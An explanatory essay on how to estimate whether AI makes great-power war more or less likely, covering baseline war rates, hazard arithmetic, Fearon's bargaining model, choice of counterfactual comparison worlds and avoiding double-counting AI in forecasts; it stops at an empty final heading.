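# Estimating whether AI raises or lowers the risk of great-power war: the comparison world and the sign of the effect

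## What an estimate of AI's effect on war risk compares

A great-power war is a sustained armed conflict between two of the strongest states of its day, such as a war between the United States and China. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make such a war more likely, for instance by upsetting the military balance, or less likely, for instance by giving governments a more accurate picture of how the fighting would go. An estimate of AI's effect compares the world as it will probably develop with an imagined world in which AI is absent, stops advancing at some level or arrives more slowly. This imagined world is called the comparison world, or counterfactual.

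### The baseline

There is no standard list of great powers. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and leaves out Japan, Brazil, Pakistan and the European states for practical reasons. The choice of states affects even the date of the last great-power war, which ended in 1945 by most counts, but in 1953 if China was already a great power when its troops fought the Americans in Korea.

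An estimate also needs a threshold for what counts as war, usually 1,000 battle deaths. A bad border clash between China and India could reach that number, and a nuclear exchange would pass it within minutes. AI might raise the risk of one and lower the risk of the other. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that technology has already made war rarer but deadlier. If so, a fall in the probability of war would not necessarily mean fewer expected deaths.

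The main problem with any baseline is the small number of cases. The standard dataset, Correlates of War, contains 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, or one every 1.91 years on average, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Most were small wars between lesser states. For the very large ones, 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who counted about two "general wars" a century over five centuries, each involving at least two-thirds of the great powers. Read naively, that rate implies an annual hazard of 2%, where the annual hazard is the probability that war starts in a given year if it has not started before.

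If the hazard had stayed at 2% a year since 1945, eighty years without a general war would have had about a 20% chance of happening, so the long peace could be luck. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, fitted statistical models to the data and found no sign that the likelihood of a large war had changed in 200 years. But there have been so few large wars that a real decline could easily go undetected. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset is quoted calling war "an inherently rare event" and saying that this makes the debate about trends hard to settle.

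Published estimates differ partly because they describe different events. The forecasts below are either 80,000 Hours' own or ones it reports from Metaculus, a platform that pools many people's predictions. The last column is calculated by spreading the risk evenly over the years, counting from 2023.

| Estimate | What counts | Horizon | Probability | Implied annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
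| Historical rate, continued | General war | 80 years | about 80% | 2% |
| 80,000 Hours, forecast | 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with the US, China, Russia or India on each side | before 2050 | about 30% | 1.3% |
| 80,000 Hours, adjusted historical rate | "Major great power war" | by 2100 | 45% | 0.8% |
| Metaculus, March 2023 | Over 10 million deaths, and states with over 30% of world GDP or half the world's people | before 2050 | 20% | 0.8% |
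| Metaculus, June 2023 | US–China war, 1,000 battle deaths in a year | before 2035 | 17% | 1.6% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile because a US–China war is only one of the wars that the 30% forecast covers, yet its implied hazard is higher. Perhaps the forecasters thought the coming decade was more dangerous than later ones, or the Metaculus crowd was more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours. Reasonable baselines commonly differ by a factor of two here, and the Metaculus figures are more than three years old.

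A forecaster who puts the risk of great-power war at 30% has already taken AI into account. 80,000 Hours, for example, lists AI among the considerations behind its figure. The 30% therefore describes the risk in a world with AI, and multiplying it by a separate "AI effect" would count AI twice. The historical rate of great-power war comes from centuries without advanced AI, so it is closer to an estimate for the comparison world, if the past still applies.

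Surveys are also easy to misread, because the share of respondents who expect a war is not the probability of one. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which asked 447 strategists and foresight practitioners in late 2025 about the next ten years. More than 40% expected a world war. *Welcome to 2035* (Atlantic Council, 2025) reported a share of 40% the year before and defined such a war as a multifront conflict among great powers. If every respondent had thought a world war 45% likely and answered with the more likely outcome, the survey would have shown 0%.

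### The signed effect and the multiplier

The signed effect is war risk in the world with AI minus war risk in the comparison world, so it is negative if AI lowers risk. The risk multiplier is the first risk divided by the second, so it is below 1 if AI lowers risk. Multipliers are useful when several causes act at once, but they don't show how large the baseline risk is, and doubling a very small risk adds very little.

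Suppose, for illustration, that the annual hazard in the comparison world is 0.5%. The chance of avoiding war is then 0.995 over one year and 0.995 to the tenth power, or 0.951, over ten years, so the ten-year risk is about 4.9%. If AI lowers the hazard to 0.4%, the ten-year risk is 3.9%, the signed effect is minus 1 percentage point and the multiplier is 0.8. If AI raises the hazard to 0.8%, the ten-year risk is 7.7%, the signed effect is plus 2.8 points and the multiplier is about 1.6.

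Over long horizons, a multiplier on the hazard of war differs from the multiplier on the cumulative risk. Doubling an annual hazard of 2% raises the risk over eighty years from 80% to 96%, a multiplier of only 1.2, because the risk was already near its ceiling. Researchers therefore have to specify whether their multiplier applies to the hazard or to the cumulative risk.

The hazard can also change over time, and then the sign of AI's effect can depend on the time horizon. For example, AI might raise the hazard to 2% a year for three unstable years and then hold it at 0.1%, while the comparison world stays at 0.5%. AI would then raise the risk of war over ten years from 4.9% to 6.5%, but lower it over thirty years from 14% to 8.4%. Two people who agree on all these assumptions could still disagree about whether AI makes war more likely if neither has named an end date.

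Waiting to see whether war breaks out won't quickly settle whether AI raises or lowers the risk. If the risk of war is 0.5% a year, the chance of a decade without war is about 95%, and doubling the risk only lowers that chance to about 90%. An estimate therefore has to rely on reasoning about causes, which requires some account of why wars start.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

The most useful account for this purpose is a bargaining model from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things that both sides value and both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in. Even a winner that gains more than it loses would have done better this way, so an explanation has to identify what stopped the two sides from reaching a deal without fighting.

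Two states, A and B, can divide a good worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and war causes losses of c_A to A and c_B to B, measured against the value of the good. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If a deal gives A a share x and B the rest, A prefers it to war when x > p − c_A. B prefers it when 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, or x < p + c_B. Both states therefore prefer a deal to war if x is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of that range is c_A + c_B, so the greater the losses from war, the more deals there are that would avoid it.

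With p = 0.6, c_A = 0.1 and c_B = 0.15, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.75. If A is stronger, it gets a bigger share, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

The result assumes that there is a true probability p that one side would win, that leaders don't enjoy all-or-nothing gambles, and that the disputed good can be divided. Fearon thought none of these assumptions was very demanding. He then asked why rational states might still go to war, and gave three explanations.

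**Private information** can prevent a deal because each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't. Suppose A still believes it would win with probability 0.6, while B, because of what it privately knows, puts its own chance at 0.7. A then holds out for at least 0.5 and B for at least 0.55. Those shares add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole, so no deal can satisfy both.

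War can happen even when both sides agree on p. If A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, it might be either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal odds. A can demand just under 0.65, which B accepts in either case, or just under 0.95, which B accepts only if its cost is high. The larger demand leads to war half the time, but a rational A still makes it because it is worth about 0.73 to A on average, more than the smaller demand.

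A has reason to doubt what B says about its costs, because a B with high costs would claim low ones to get a better deal. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not stand by while Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, and the German foreign secretary dismissed such talk as "blustering". Disclosing an advantage can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He based his estimate on good intelligence and a well-prepared plan. Japan might have won concessions by explaining the plan to the Russians, but the plan would then no longer have worked.

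**Commitment problems.** Sometimes both sides can see a deal that is better than war, but one of them can't be relied on to keep it later. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war, a war begun now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Suppose the disputed good yields 1 every year, and each year's yield is worth 0.9 of the year before, so the stream is worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 today and will be 0.7 from next year on. War reduces each side's payoff by 2, whoever wins.

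If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole good this year, worth 1. From next year A will be stronger and will demand 0.9 of the good, the most it can take without making B prefer war. B's remaining share is worth 0.9 in total over all later years. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B, less than the 4 it expects from fighting, so B attacks. An even split for ever would be worth 5 to each side, and both would prefer it to war, but A cannot commit to keeping it once it is stronger. B attacks to avoid the worse peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect A to attack.

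A large advantage for whoever strikes first creates a similar problem. If A in the one-off example wins with probability 0.7 when it attacks and 0.5 when it waits for B to attack, the range of splits that neither side wants to break shrinks from 0.5–0.75 to 0.6–0.65. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, but a narrower range makes it easier for other problems to cause one.

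**Indivisible stakes.** States may fight over something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon found this the least convincing of his explanations for war, because states can pay each other off, link one issue to another or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery, for example, works only if the loser accepts the result.

This argument assumes that each state acts as one rational person, and Fearon acknowledged that it leaves out other causes of war. Leaders make mistakes, and two staffs with identical information can reach different conclusions about a war because the world is complicated. Machines can also malfunction, and pilots can get lost. At the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace through a navigation error, and both sides sent up fighters, the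 American ones carrying nuclear weapons. A leader may also gain glory from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The costs in the model are then smaller for the leader than for the country, or even negative, and the bargaining range can disappear.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is much like explaining why a coin landed heads. This is a good reason to speak of a hazard of war. AI can raise or lower the probability of war even if nobody can later identify a war it caused or prevented.

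### Why the sign is open

AI can strengthen or weaken each of these causes. For example, better analysis of satellite images and intercepted signals could reduce private information by bringing two governments' estimates of p closer together, but AI capabilities also give governments something new to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that a rival can judge the size of a data centre from orbit but can hardly tell what algorithms run inside it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and people, but its remark that AI capabilities are notoriously hard to measure also holds between states.

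AI could ease commitment problems by making it easier to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, but it could also worsen them by shifting power between states faster than any agreement could adapt. AI advice might catch a leader's mistake, or introduce errors too quickly for anyone to correct them. A ruler who needs fewer human soldiers may be less affected by a war's harm, though the same technology could help voters monitor that ruler more closely.

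Knowing which cause of war AI affects is not always enough to tell whether it raises or lowers the risk. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* guesses that more openness about AI capabilities would probably lower the risk, but adds that a country might learn something frightening about its rival. Both can happen in the model. If openness shows that the two sides are roughly level, their estimates of p converge and a deal becomes possible again. If it shows that the rival will be far ahead in two years, they also stop disagreeing about p, but the state that is falling behind can now see its decline coming and has a reason to attack first.

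## Choose the comparison world

Two people can agree on how AI will develop and how likely a great-power war is over the next twenty years, but still disagree about whether AI raises the risk if they compare that future with different worlds. The table lists four comparison worlds and the question each one suits.

| Comparison world | Question | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever develops AI | Has AI as a whole made great-power war more or less likely? | A historian |
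| AI stays at the level of a stated date | How much will further progress change the risk? | A forecaster |
| AI advances more slowly | Would a slowdown make war less likely? | A government weighing a slowdown |
| The same AI arrives without a race, or states put it to different uses | Which projects would lower the risk most? | A funder |

A historian in 2100 might ask whether AI made the century more peaceful, much as historians now ask whether nuclear weapons kept the peace after 1945. That question is about AI as a whole, so the comparison is a world that never had AI.

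A forecaster in 2026 usually has a narrower question, which is whether further progress in AI should change the estimate, since today's AI is already part of the world whose risks are being estimated. The comparison is then a world in which AI stays where it was on a stated date, but the date alone doesn't settle whether only the models stay the same or their use does too. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note that institutions still have a lot of work to do to fit existing AI into what they do, and that a model can manage many otherwise impossible tasks if it has enough computing power to reason for longer. So if only the models were frozen in 2026, armies would go on finding uses for them, and more chips would make them more capable.

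A government weighing a slowdown can't uninvent AI and probably can't halt progress everywhere, so it should compare the expected world with one in which AI advances more slowly. Whether that slower world would be safer is disputed.

A funder has even less influence over when AI arrives. A grant for sensors that could verify an agreement on AI will hardly change that date, though it might change what states do with AI. The comparison world therefore has the same AI, but states use it differently or develop it without racing each other. However, racing is one reason AI is developing quickly, so without a race the same AI might arrive years later, and the comparison would then also include a slowdown.

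### One forecast, three effects

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of great-power war over the next 20 years at 10% if AI develops as it probably will. The researcher also estimates the risk in three comparison worlds.

| Comparison world | Risk in that world | Risk with AI as expected | Signed effect | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12% | 10% | −2 points | 0.83 |
| AI frozen in 2026 | 8% | 10% | +2 points | 1.25 |
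| Slower AI | 11% | 10% | −1 point | 0.91 |

The researcher could correctly say that AI makes war less likely or that it makes war more likely, depending on the comparison world. Compared with no AI at all, the AI of 2026 lowers the risk from 12% to 8%, and later progress raises it to 10%. This might happen if current systems mostly gave governments better information while later ones upset the balance of power.

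The risk is higher with slower AI than with either frozen AI or AI that progresses as expected, perhaps because the unstable period lasts longer. A government that had seen only the comparison with frozen AI would conclude, correctly on these numbers, that further progress is dangerous. But if it then slowed AI down, it would raise the risk by a point.

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, points out that the choice of comparison can decide how people judge an event. The conventional view is that the Allied victory in the First World War was good because it kept Germany from dominating Europe. But it was a disaster for Poland's Jews, since a victorious Germany would almost certainly have had no Hitler and carried out no Holocaust. Lebow wonders how often people choose a counterfactual to justify a position they already hold. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal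 Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns against such "counterfactuals of convenience".

An AI enthusiast could pick the first row of the table, and a critic could pick the second. One safeguard is to choose the comparison based on the decision at hand before estimating any risks.

### Tests for a usable comparison world

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that without experiments, researchers can test a causal claim only by finding real cases in which the cause was absent or by imagining the same case without it. Comparing real cases would be better, but great-power wars are so rare, and advanced AI so new, that an estimate of AI's effect has to rely heavily on imagined ones.

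The political scientist John Mueller had the same difficulty when he argued that the great powers would have stayed at peace after 1945 even without nuclear weapons. He thought that memories of the Second World War, satisfaction with the status quo, Soviet ideology and the fear of escalation would have been enough. But he had no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare. In such cases, Fearon says, support for the argument has to come from historical facts and from general principles that are credible on other grounds.

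Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, drew up the best-known list of tests for telling good imagined worlds from bad ones, and Lebow later adapted it. One test, the "minimal rewrite", is to change as little history as possible. For example, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car stopped in front of his assassin in Sarajevo because the cars ahead had taken a wrong turn. To imagine 1914 without the assassination, a historian only has to keep the procession on its planned route.

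A world without AI would require rewriting much more of history. Lebow calls Mueller's world without nuclear weapons a "miracle" counterfactual, because removing them would mean rewriting a century of science and politics. Small changes to that history could plausibly have altered only when the weapons arrived.

AI is similar. According to Pruet and colleagues, training neural networks with more than two hidden layers still seemed very difficult in 2006. Six years later, a team at the University of Toronto beat the previous best results in image recognition with an eight-layer network. The team wrote that it could improve its results just by waiting for faster graphics chips and bigger datasets. If that team had never existed, the chips and data would still have come, and someone else would probably have combined them a few years later. Small changes of this kind slow AI progress. A world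 with no AI would have to lack fast computers or large stores of data, so its armies and economies would be hard to recognise.

Another test is cotenability, a term Fearon takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An imagined change passes this test if the facts used in the argument could still have been true after the change. The economist Robert Fogel argued that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, because people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too.

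A world with huge computers and satellite images would very probably have developed AI as well. Someone would therefore repeat Fogel's mistake by arguing that the absence of AI would hardly matter, since armies would have used those computers and ordinary software to analyse their images instead.

Cotenability also rules out taking an expected future and removing only the AI. Mueller went through the Cold War as it happened, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, and asked whether anything would have turned out differently without nuclear weapons. Lebow replies that Khrushchev would have had little reason to send conventionally armed missiles to Cuba, so the crisis would probably not have happened. A forecaster can't take the likely US–China crises of the 2030s and remove AI from each one, because some of them may be about AI or the chips it needs. AI's effect includes the absence of those crises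 from the comparison world and any crises that would replace them there.

The argument gets weaker as the chain of events between the imagined change and the outcome gets longer. Lebow calculates that if each of five steps has a 50% chance, the whole chain has a chance of only 3%. This matters less for an estimate of risk, which can average over many possible chains, than for a story about one particular war. Still, a researcher who puts the risk without AI at 12% has to imagine decades of altered history before the 20-year period begins. A great-power war might have broken out in that world by 2026, so the researcher also has to assume that none did.

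A changed history can also return to its old course. If the Spanish Armada had landed an army in 1588, Spain would almost certainly have conquered England. But the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think England would soon have thrown off Spanish rule, because the next Spanish king was far less capable. Similarly, states would have strong reasons to develop AI if nobody had done so yet, and to resume work on it if everyone had stopped. The frozen world has the same problem, because if AI could still advance, something would have to keep every state from advancing it for the full twenty years.

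Imagining a world without AI is still legitimate, even if AI was bound to come, as many people believe. Elster thought researchers shouldn't imagine away something that had to happen according to their own theories, but Fearon disagrees. He thinks the important question is whether removing the cause would also change other things that affect the outcome. A critic of the no-AI comparison therefore has to name such a change and explain how it would affect the risk of war.

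Fearon expects small causes, such as single policy decisions, to pass this test more easily than big ones like nationalism. That favours comparisons with a modest slowdown or a different use of AI. Lebow thinks considering only small changes is too restrictive, because it prevents researchers from ever examining large causes. Both Lebow and Levy see miracle worlds as useful for exploring what a theory implies. For example, one could use the bargaining model of war to ask what happens if neither side has AI to analyse its intelligence.

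A precise number for the no-AI world is harder to defend. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng showed that answers to "what if" questions far outside the observed data depend heavily on the choice of model (PoliSciData's *When History Misleads* summarises their work). The example's 12% for the no-AI world should therefore have a much wider margin of error than the 11%.

### Specify the intervention

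Even a comparison world that passes these tests may leave the effect undefined if nobody has specified how that world comes about. The standard example, from medicine, is the finding in many studies that obese people die younger. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) argue that these studies do not specify which interventions on body mass index are being compared. A person could reach an index of 25 by exercising, by smoking heavily or by falling ill. Because these routes lead to different chances of survival, there is no single answer to how long that person would live at an index of 25. Statisticians call the missing condition consistency, which requires the outcome under a treatment to be the same however a person comes to receive it. Comparing an hour of exercise a day with none comes much closer to meeting this condition.

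"AI frozen in 2026" has the same problem. Progress might stop because the technical methods no longer work, because the great powers sign a treaty and keep it, or because a crisis cuts off the supply of chips. Suppose, again for illustration, that the 20-year risk of war is 8% after the technical failure, 5% with the treaty and 15% after the crisis. If the risk in the expected world is 10%, the estimated effect of AI is then plus 2, plus 5 or minus 5 percentage points, although AI stops at the same level in all three cases.

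In the treaty case, much of the lower risk may have nothing to do with AI, because great powers that trust each other enough to keep such a treaty are probably less likely to fight anyway. Crediting the whole difference to the freeze would therefore overstate its effect.

One could object that obesity can have an effect of its own even if every practical way of losing weight has side effects. The side effects would make that effect harder to measure, but not meaningless. The same could be true of AI. For a theoretical question, a researcher could reasonably stipulate that AI stops improving and nothing else changes directly. The technical failure comes closest to this. But a government can't order a technical failure, so for a policy decision, the relevant intervention is the policy itself, including its side effects.

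The word "AI" is also a problem because it covers many treatments, from narrow systems, such as software that recognises targets in drone footage, to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, although authors define the term differently. Pruet and colleagues restrict their analysis to advanced systems that can plan, reason and coordinate, and exclude narrow uses such as image recognition and the last stages of targeting. They add that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised tasks.

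These treatments can affect the risk of war differently. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. This could expose missile submarines, which deter an attack only as long as they are hard to find. A limit on general research systems might prevent that, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not. An estimate of "the effect of AI" combines both kinds of system, so its sign can depend on how much of each the researcher has in mind.

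Fearon says that to show one cause mattered more than another, a researcher needs at least two imagined cases, each with one cause present and the other absent. Someone who claims that general AI matters more for war than autonomous weapons should therefore describe a world with only general AI and another with only autonomous weapons. A funder choosing between a project on general AI and one on autonomous weapons would need both worlds.

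### Claims without a comparison

Published claims about AI and war often leave the comparison unstated. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* says that "AI may increase the risks of war breaking out". It argues that aggressors often attack because a new technology has convinced them they will win quickly, and that AI could give them this illusion again. Its examples include Germany's railways in 1914, American precision weapons in Iraq in 2003 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

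The historical pattern is plausible, but most of these leaders became overconfident without AI. If AI had never existed, hypersonic missiles or cheap drones might have encouraged the same mistake. The argument shows that AI can contribute to a war, but to show that AI raises the risk compared with a world without it, one would also have to argue that it causes more overconfidence than whatever armies would have bought instead. The claim is easier to defend when the comparison is a world where AI stays at its 2026 level, because each further advance gives leaders another chance to believe in a quick victory.

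The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a blog post, finds "good reason to think that AGI would increase the probability of war". Its two main reasons are that AGI could make war cheaper and that it could be so hard to detect that states couldn't enforce a pact against using it. Presumably war would be cheaper than it is now, but the post doesn't specify whether it is comparing a world with AGI to the present, to a future with less capable AI or to a future with no AI.

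The post then qualifies its conclusion by saying that if AGI improved itself so fast that one country gained a permanent lead, war would probably become less likely, because no rival could resist. If AGI developed more slowly and several countries had similar systems, it gives reasons why the risk could rise or fall. Both scenarios include AGI, so comparing them can't show whether AGI raises the risk compared with no AGI.

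The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could leave leaders less time to decide and lower the political costs of war. Here too it matters whether leaders would have less time than they have today, or less than they would have in 2040 with faster missiles and ordinary software.

People who collect estimates from experts should describe the comparison world to them and word the description carefully. Lebow reports an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban Missile Crisis had been. Some experts answered without reading anything first, others first read about three points at which events could have gone differently, and a third group also read arguments for why each was plausible. The more detail the experts read, the less inevitable they judged the outcome. A survey that describes the future with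 AI vividly and the comparison world in half a sentence could distort the answers in the same way.

A well-specified estimate should be able to fill in this sentence:

> Between [start] and [end], the probability of [which war, above what threshold] is [x]% if [AI develops as expected], and [y]% if instead [what is different about AI, and from when] because [how the difference comes about].

With the invented numbers above, the sentence might read, "Between 2027 and 2046, the probability of a US–China war with at least 1,000 battle deaths is 10% if AI keeps advancing at its recent pace, and 8% if no model improves on the best of 2026 because the technical methods stop working."

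## Decide what else differs in the comparison world

A world with less AI would differ from the expected one in other ways. For example, the United States might never have restricted chip sales to China, and Taiwan's chip factories might matter less. A researcher can hold each of these facts fixed or let it change along with AI, and this choice can alter the estimate as much as any assumption about AI itself.

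### What to hold fixed

In most cases, the comparison world should differ from the world with AI in everything AI caused and in nothing else. The difference in war risk between the two then includes both the direct and indirect effects of AI. Statisticians call this the total effect.

It sometimes makes sense to hold a consequence of AI fixed. Suppose the 20-year risk of war is 10% in the expected world, 8% in a world with neither AI nor the chip controls it led to, and 9% in a world without AI but with the same controls. AI then raises the risk by 2 points in total, but by only 1 point if the controls are held fixed. The smaller number is useful to a government that will keep the controls whatever happens. But it is the wrong measure of whether AI has made war more likely, because it leaves out the 1 point that the controls add.

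US export controls on chips are partly a consequence of AI. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and military AI was one of its main reasons. It also cited supercomputers that can model nuclear weapons. In 2020 it had already cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from leading chipmakers, for reasons that had little to do with AI. A world without AI would probably have the Huawei measures and a milder version of the 2022 rules.

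China claimed Taiwan long before the island made the world's most advanced chips, so that dispute stays in the comparison world. The factories stay too, because phones and ordinary computers need their chips, but both governments would probably value them less. It is unclear whether this would make war less likely. China would gain less by taking the island, but it would also lose less if the fighting destroyed the factories, and the United States would have less reason to defend them.

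In a world without AI, companies would spend some of the money they now invest in AI on other projects, so the economy would shrink by less than the full amount of that investment. For war risk, the relative growth of the two rivals probably matters more than the total. Suppose that without AI the American economy grows by 2% a year and the Chinese by 4%, and that AI raises these rates to 3% and 4.5%. Over 20 years, China's economy grows by 47% relative to America's without AI, but by only 34% with it. A researcher who assumed the same growth rates in both worlds would miss this change in the balance of power.

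The rivalry between the United States and China predates the AI boom. The National Security Archive recounts how a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American plane and its crew of two dozen during a standoff of nearly two weeks. The comparison world should therefore include the rivalry, but without whatever hostility AI has added. That added hostility may be hard to estimate, because without AI the two countries might have quarrelled more about telecoms or shipbuilding.

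Some risks depend on both AI and the rivalry. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a war over AI chips, and no chance of one if either AI or the rivalry is missing. Removing AI then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and so does removing the rivalry. Adding these effects to get 4 points would be a mistake, because the whole risk is only 2 points. For the same reason, there may be no way to divide the risk into a share due to AI and a share due to the rivalry.

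Missiles, drones, satellites and cyber weapons would still improve without AI, though probably more slowly. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, did not need modern AI. The table uses invented risks to show how assumptions about these weapons could change an estimate when AI stops advancing in 2026 in the comparison world.

| Weapons in the comparison world | 20-year risk there | Risk in the expected world | Signed effect |
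|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as they were in 2026 | 7% | 10% | +3 points |
| Improve without further AI | 9% | 10% | +1 point |
| Match those of the expected world | 9.5% | 10% | +0.5 points |

If weapons in the comparison world stay frozen for twenty years, the estimate wrongly attributes the effects of ordinary engineering over that period to AI. Giving both worlds the same weapons avoids this but omits the effect of any contribution AI makes to weapons research. In total, AI raises the risk of great-power war by 1 point.

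### What would have replaced AI

Armies without AI would use a substitute, and the estimate depends on how good it is. The best-known attempt to value a substitute is Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). The early cars that Elster objected to were a side argument. For his main figure, Fogel estimated what it would have cost in 1890 to move American farm products by river, canal, coastal ship and wagon. He allowed for slow boats and for canals that froze in winter, and he assumed that Americans without railways would have dug about 5,000 more miles of canals. The extra cost came to less than 3% of gross national product (GNP), and Fogel concluded that railways had not been indispensable to growth.

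Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) revisited the question. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties to measure each county's access to markets, then measured how much farmland rose in value as railways improved that access between 1870 and 1890. They estimated that American farmland would have been worth 60% less in 1890 without railways. The yearly loss was about 3.2% of GNP, slightly more than Fogel's figure. But they found much less scope for substitutes than Fogel did, estimating that his extra canals would have made up for only about 13% of the loss.

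Both results matter for AI. A world without railways would still have had boats, so the value of railways was only their advantage over boats. But a researcher also has to check how much a substitute could do, since new canals would have done little for many farms that depended on railways.

The American military's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, for example, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). Removing language models would therefore cut its capacity by 80%. But the older system also used AI. The journalist Katrina Manson said in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that Maven began with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. In a world with no AI at all, people would have to go through the images themselves and would probably find far fewer than 1,000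 targets a day.

The risk of war wouldn't necessarily fall by anything like 80%. If a general needs 800 targets a day to expect a quick victory, the older Maven can supply them, and language models add nothing to the temptation to attack. But a general who needs 3,000 can expect a quick victory only with language models. Similarly, losing the railways would have wiped out most of the value of farmland but only about 3% of GNP.

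AI-based sensing also has substitutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the Chinese firm Jing'an's boast that it located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft in a few days by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate the military's stealth communications. Much of the ship and flight data would exist without AI, and analysts could search it with ordinary software, though perhaps in weeks instead of days. That delay could matter a great deal in a crisis, but hardly at all to a government judging a rival's strength over several years.

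Since the 1980s, before modern AI, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human order. A comparison world without AI would therefore still have some machines that react faster than people, so an estimate should count only the speed that AI adds.

### AI that states expect

People often react to a change before it happens, which economists call an anticipation effect. If a government announces in January that a tax on cars will rise in July, some people will buy their cars in June. A study that compared July's sales with June's would overstate how much the tax reduced sales.

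States already act on the AI they expect. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the American chip controls of 2022 were meant to slow Chinese systems that did not exist yet. A comparison world that starts in 2026 already contains those controls, the data centres, the military programmes and the distrust they have caused. That starting point works for a forecaster who wants to know what further progress will do. But a historian would miss much of AI's effect by starting there, and so has to start before governments began to act on AI, perhaps in 2012.

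Researchers also have to decide what governments in the comparison world believe. In the earlier example of preventive war, state B attacks because it expects A to be much stronger next year. Suppose B expects that strength to come from AI, but in the comparison world AI stops advancing before A gains it. If nobody knows this, B attacks anyway. The war then happens in both worlds, and the estimated effect of further progress is zero, even though B attacked because of the AI it expected A to have. If everyone learns that AI has stopped advancing, B has no reason to attack, and the war counts as an effect of AI. A comparison world in which the technical methods stop working therefore needs a date on which governments find out.

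### Baselines that already contain AI

Most current forecasts of war already allow for AI, so a researcher has to remove its effect to estimate the risk in the comparison world. Suppose forecasters put the risk of war at 15%, which includes a multiplier of 1.5 for AI. Their figure for a world without AI is then 15% divided by 1.5, or 10%. Multiplying the 15% by 1.5 would count AI twice and give 22.5%.

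The researcher may also disagree with the forecasters about AI. Call the forecast F, the multiplier it already contains m, and the researcher's own multiplier M. The risk is then F/m without AI and F × M/m with it. If the forecasters had used a multiplier of only 1.2, the 15% would imply a risk of 12.5% without AI, and a researcher who prefers 1.5 would put the risk with AI at about 18.8%. (These sums apply the multiplier to the whole probability. If the 1.5 in the first example applies to the annual hazard, the risk without AI is 10.3% instead of 10%.)

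Forecasters rarely publish m, and many have probably never worked it out. It is better to ask them for two forecasts, one for the world they expect and one for a world in which no AI model improves after 2026. Dividing the first by the second gives their multiplier for AI progress after 2026. This multiplier doesn't measure the effect of AI as a whole, because both forecasts include the AI that exists in 2026.

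The historical rate of general war, 2% a year, comes from five centuries without AI, but armies adopted better guns, railways, the telegraph and aircraft during that time. The rate therefore already includes the usual effect of new military technology on the risk of war. A researcher who starts from that rate should ask how much more or less dangerous AI is than a typical new technology. Comparing AI with no new technology would count that effect twice, once in the baseline and once in the multiplier.

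The historical rate may also be too high for a century with nuclear weapons, because most of the record predates them. Current forecasts account for nuclear weapons, but they also include AI's expected effect. A careful estimate could start from both. If the historical rate adjusted for nuclear weapons gives 7%, and a current forecast with AI's effect removed gives 10%, the gap shows how uncertain the baseline is even before adding AI's effect.

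### The Chinese ship incident

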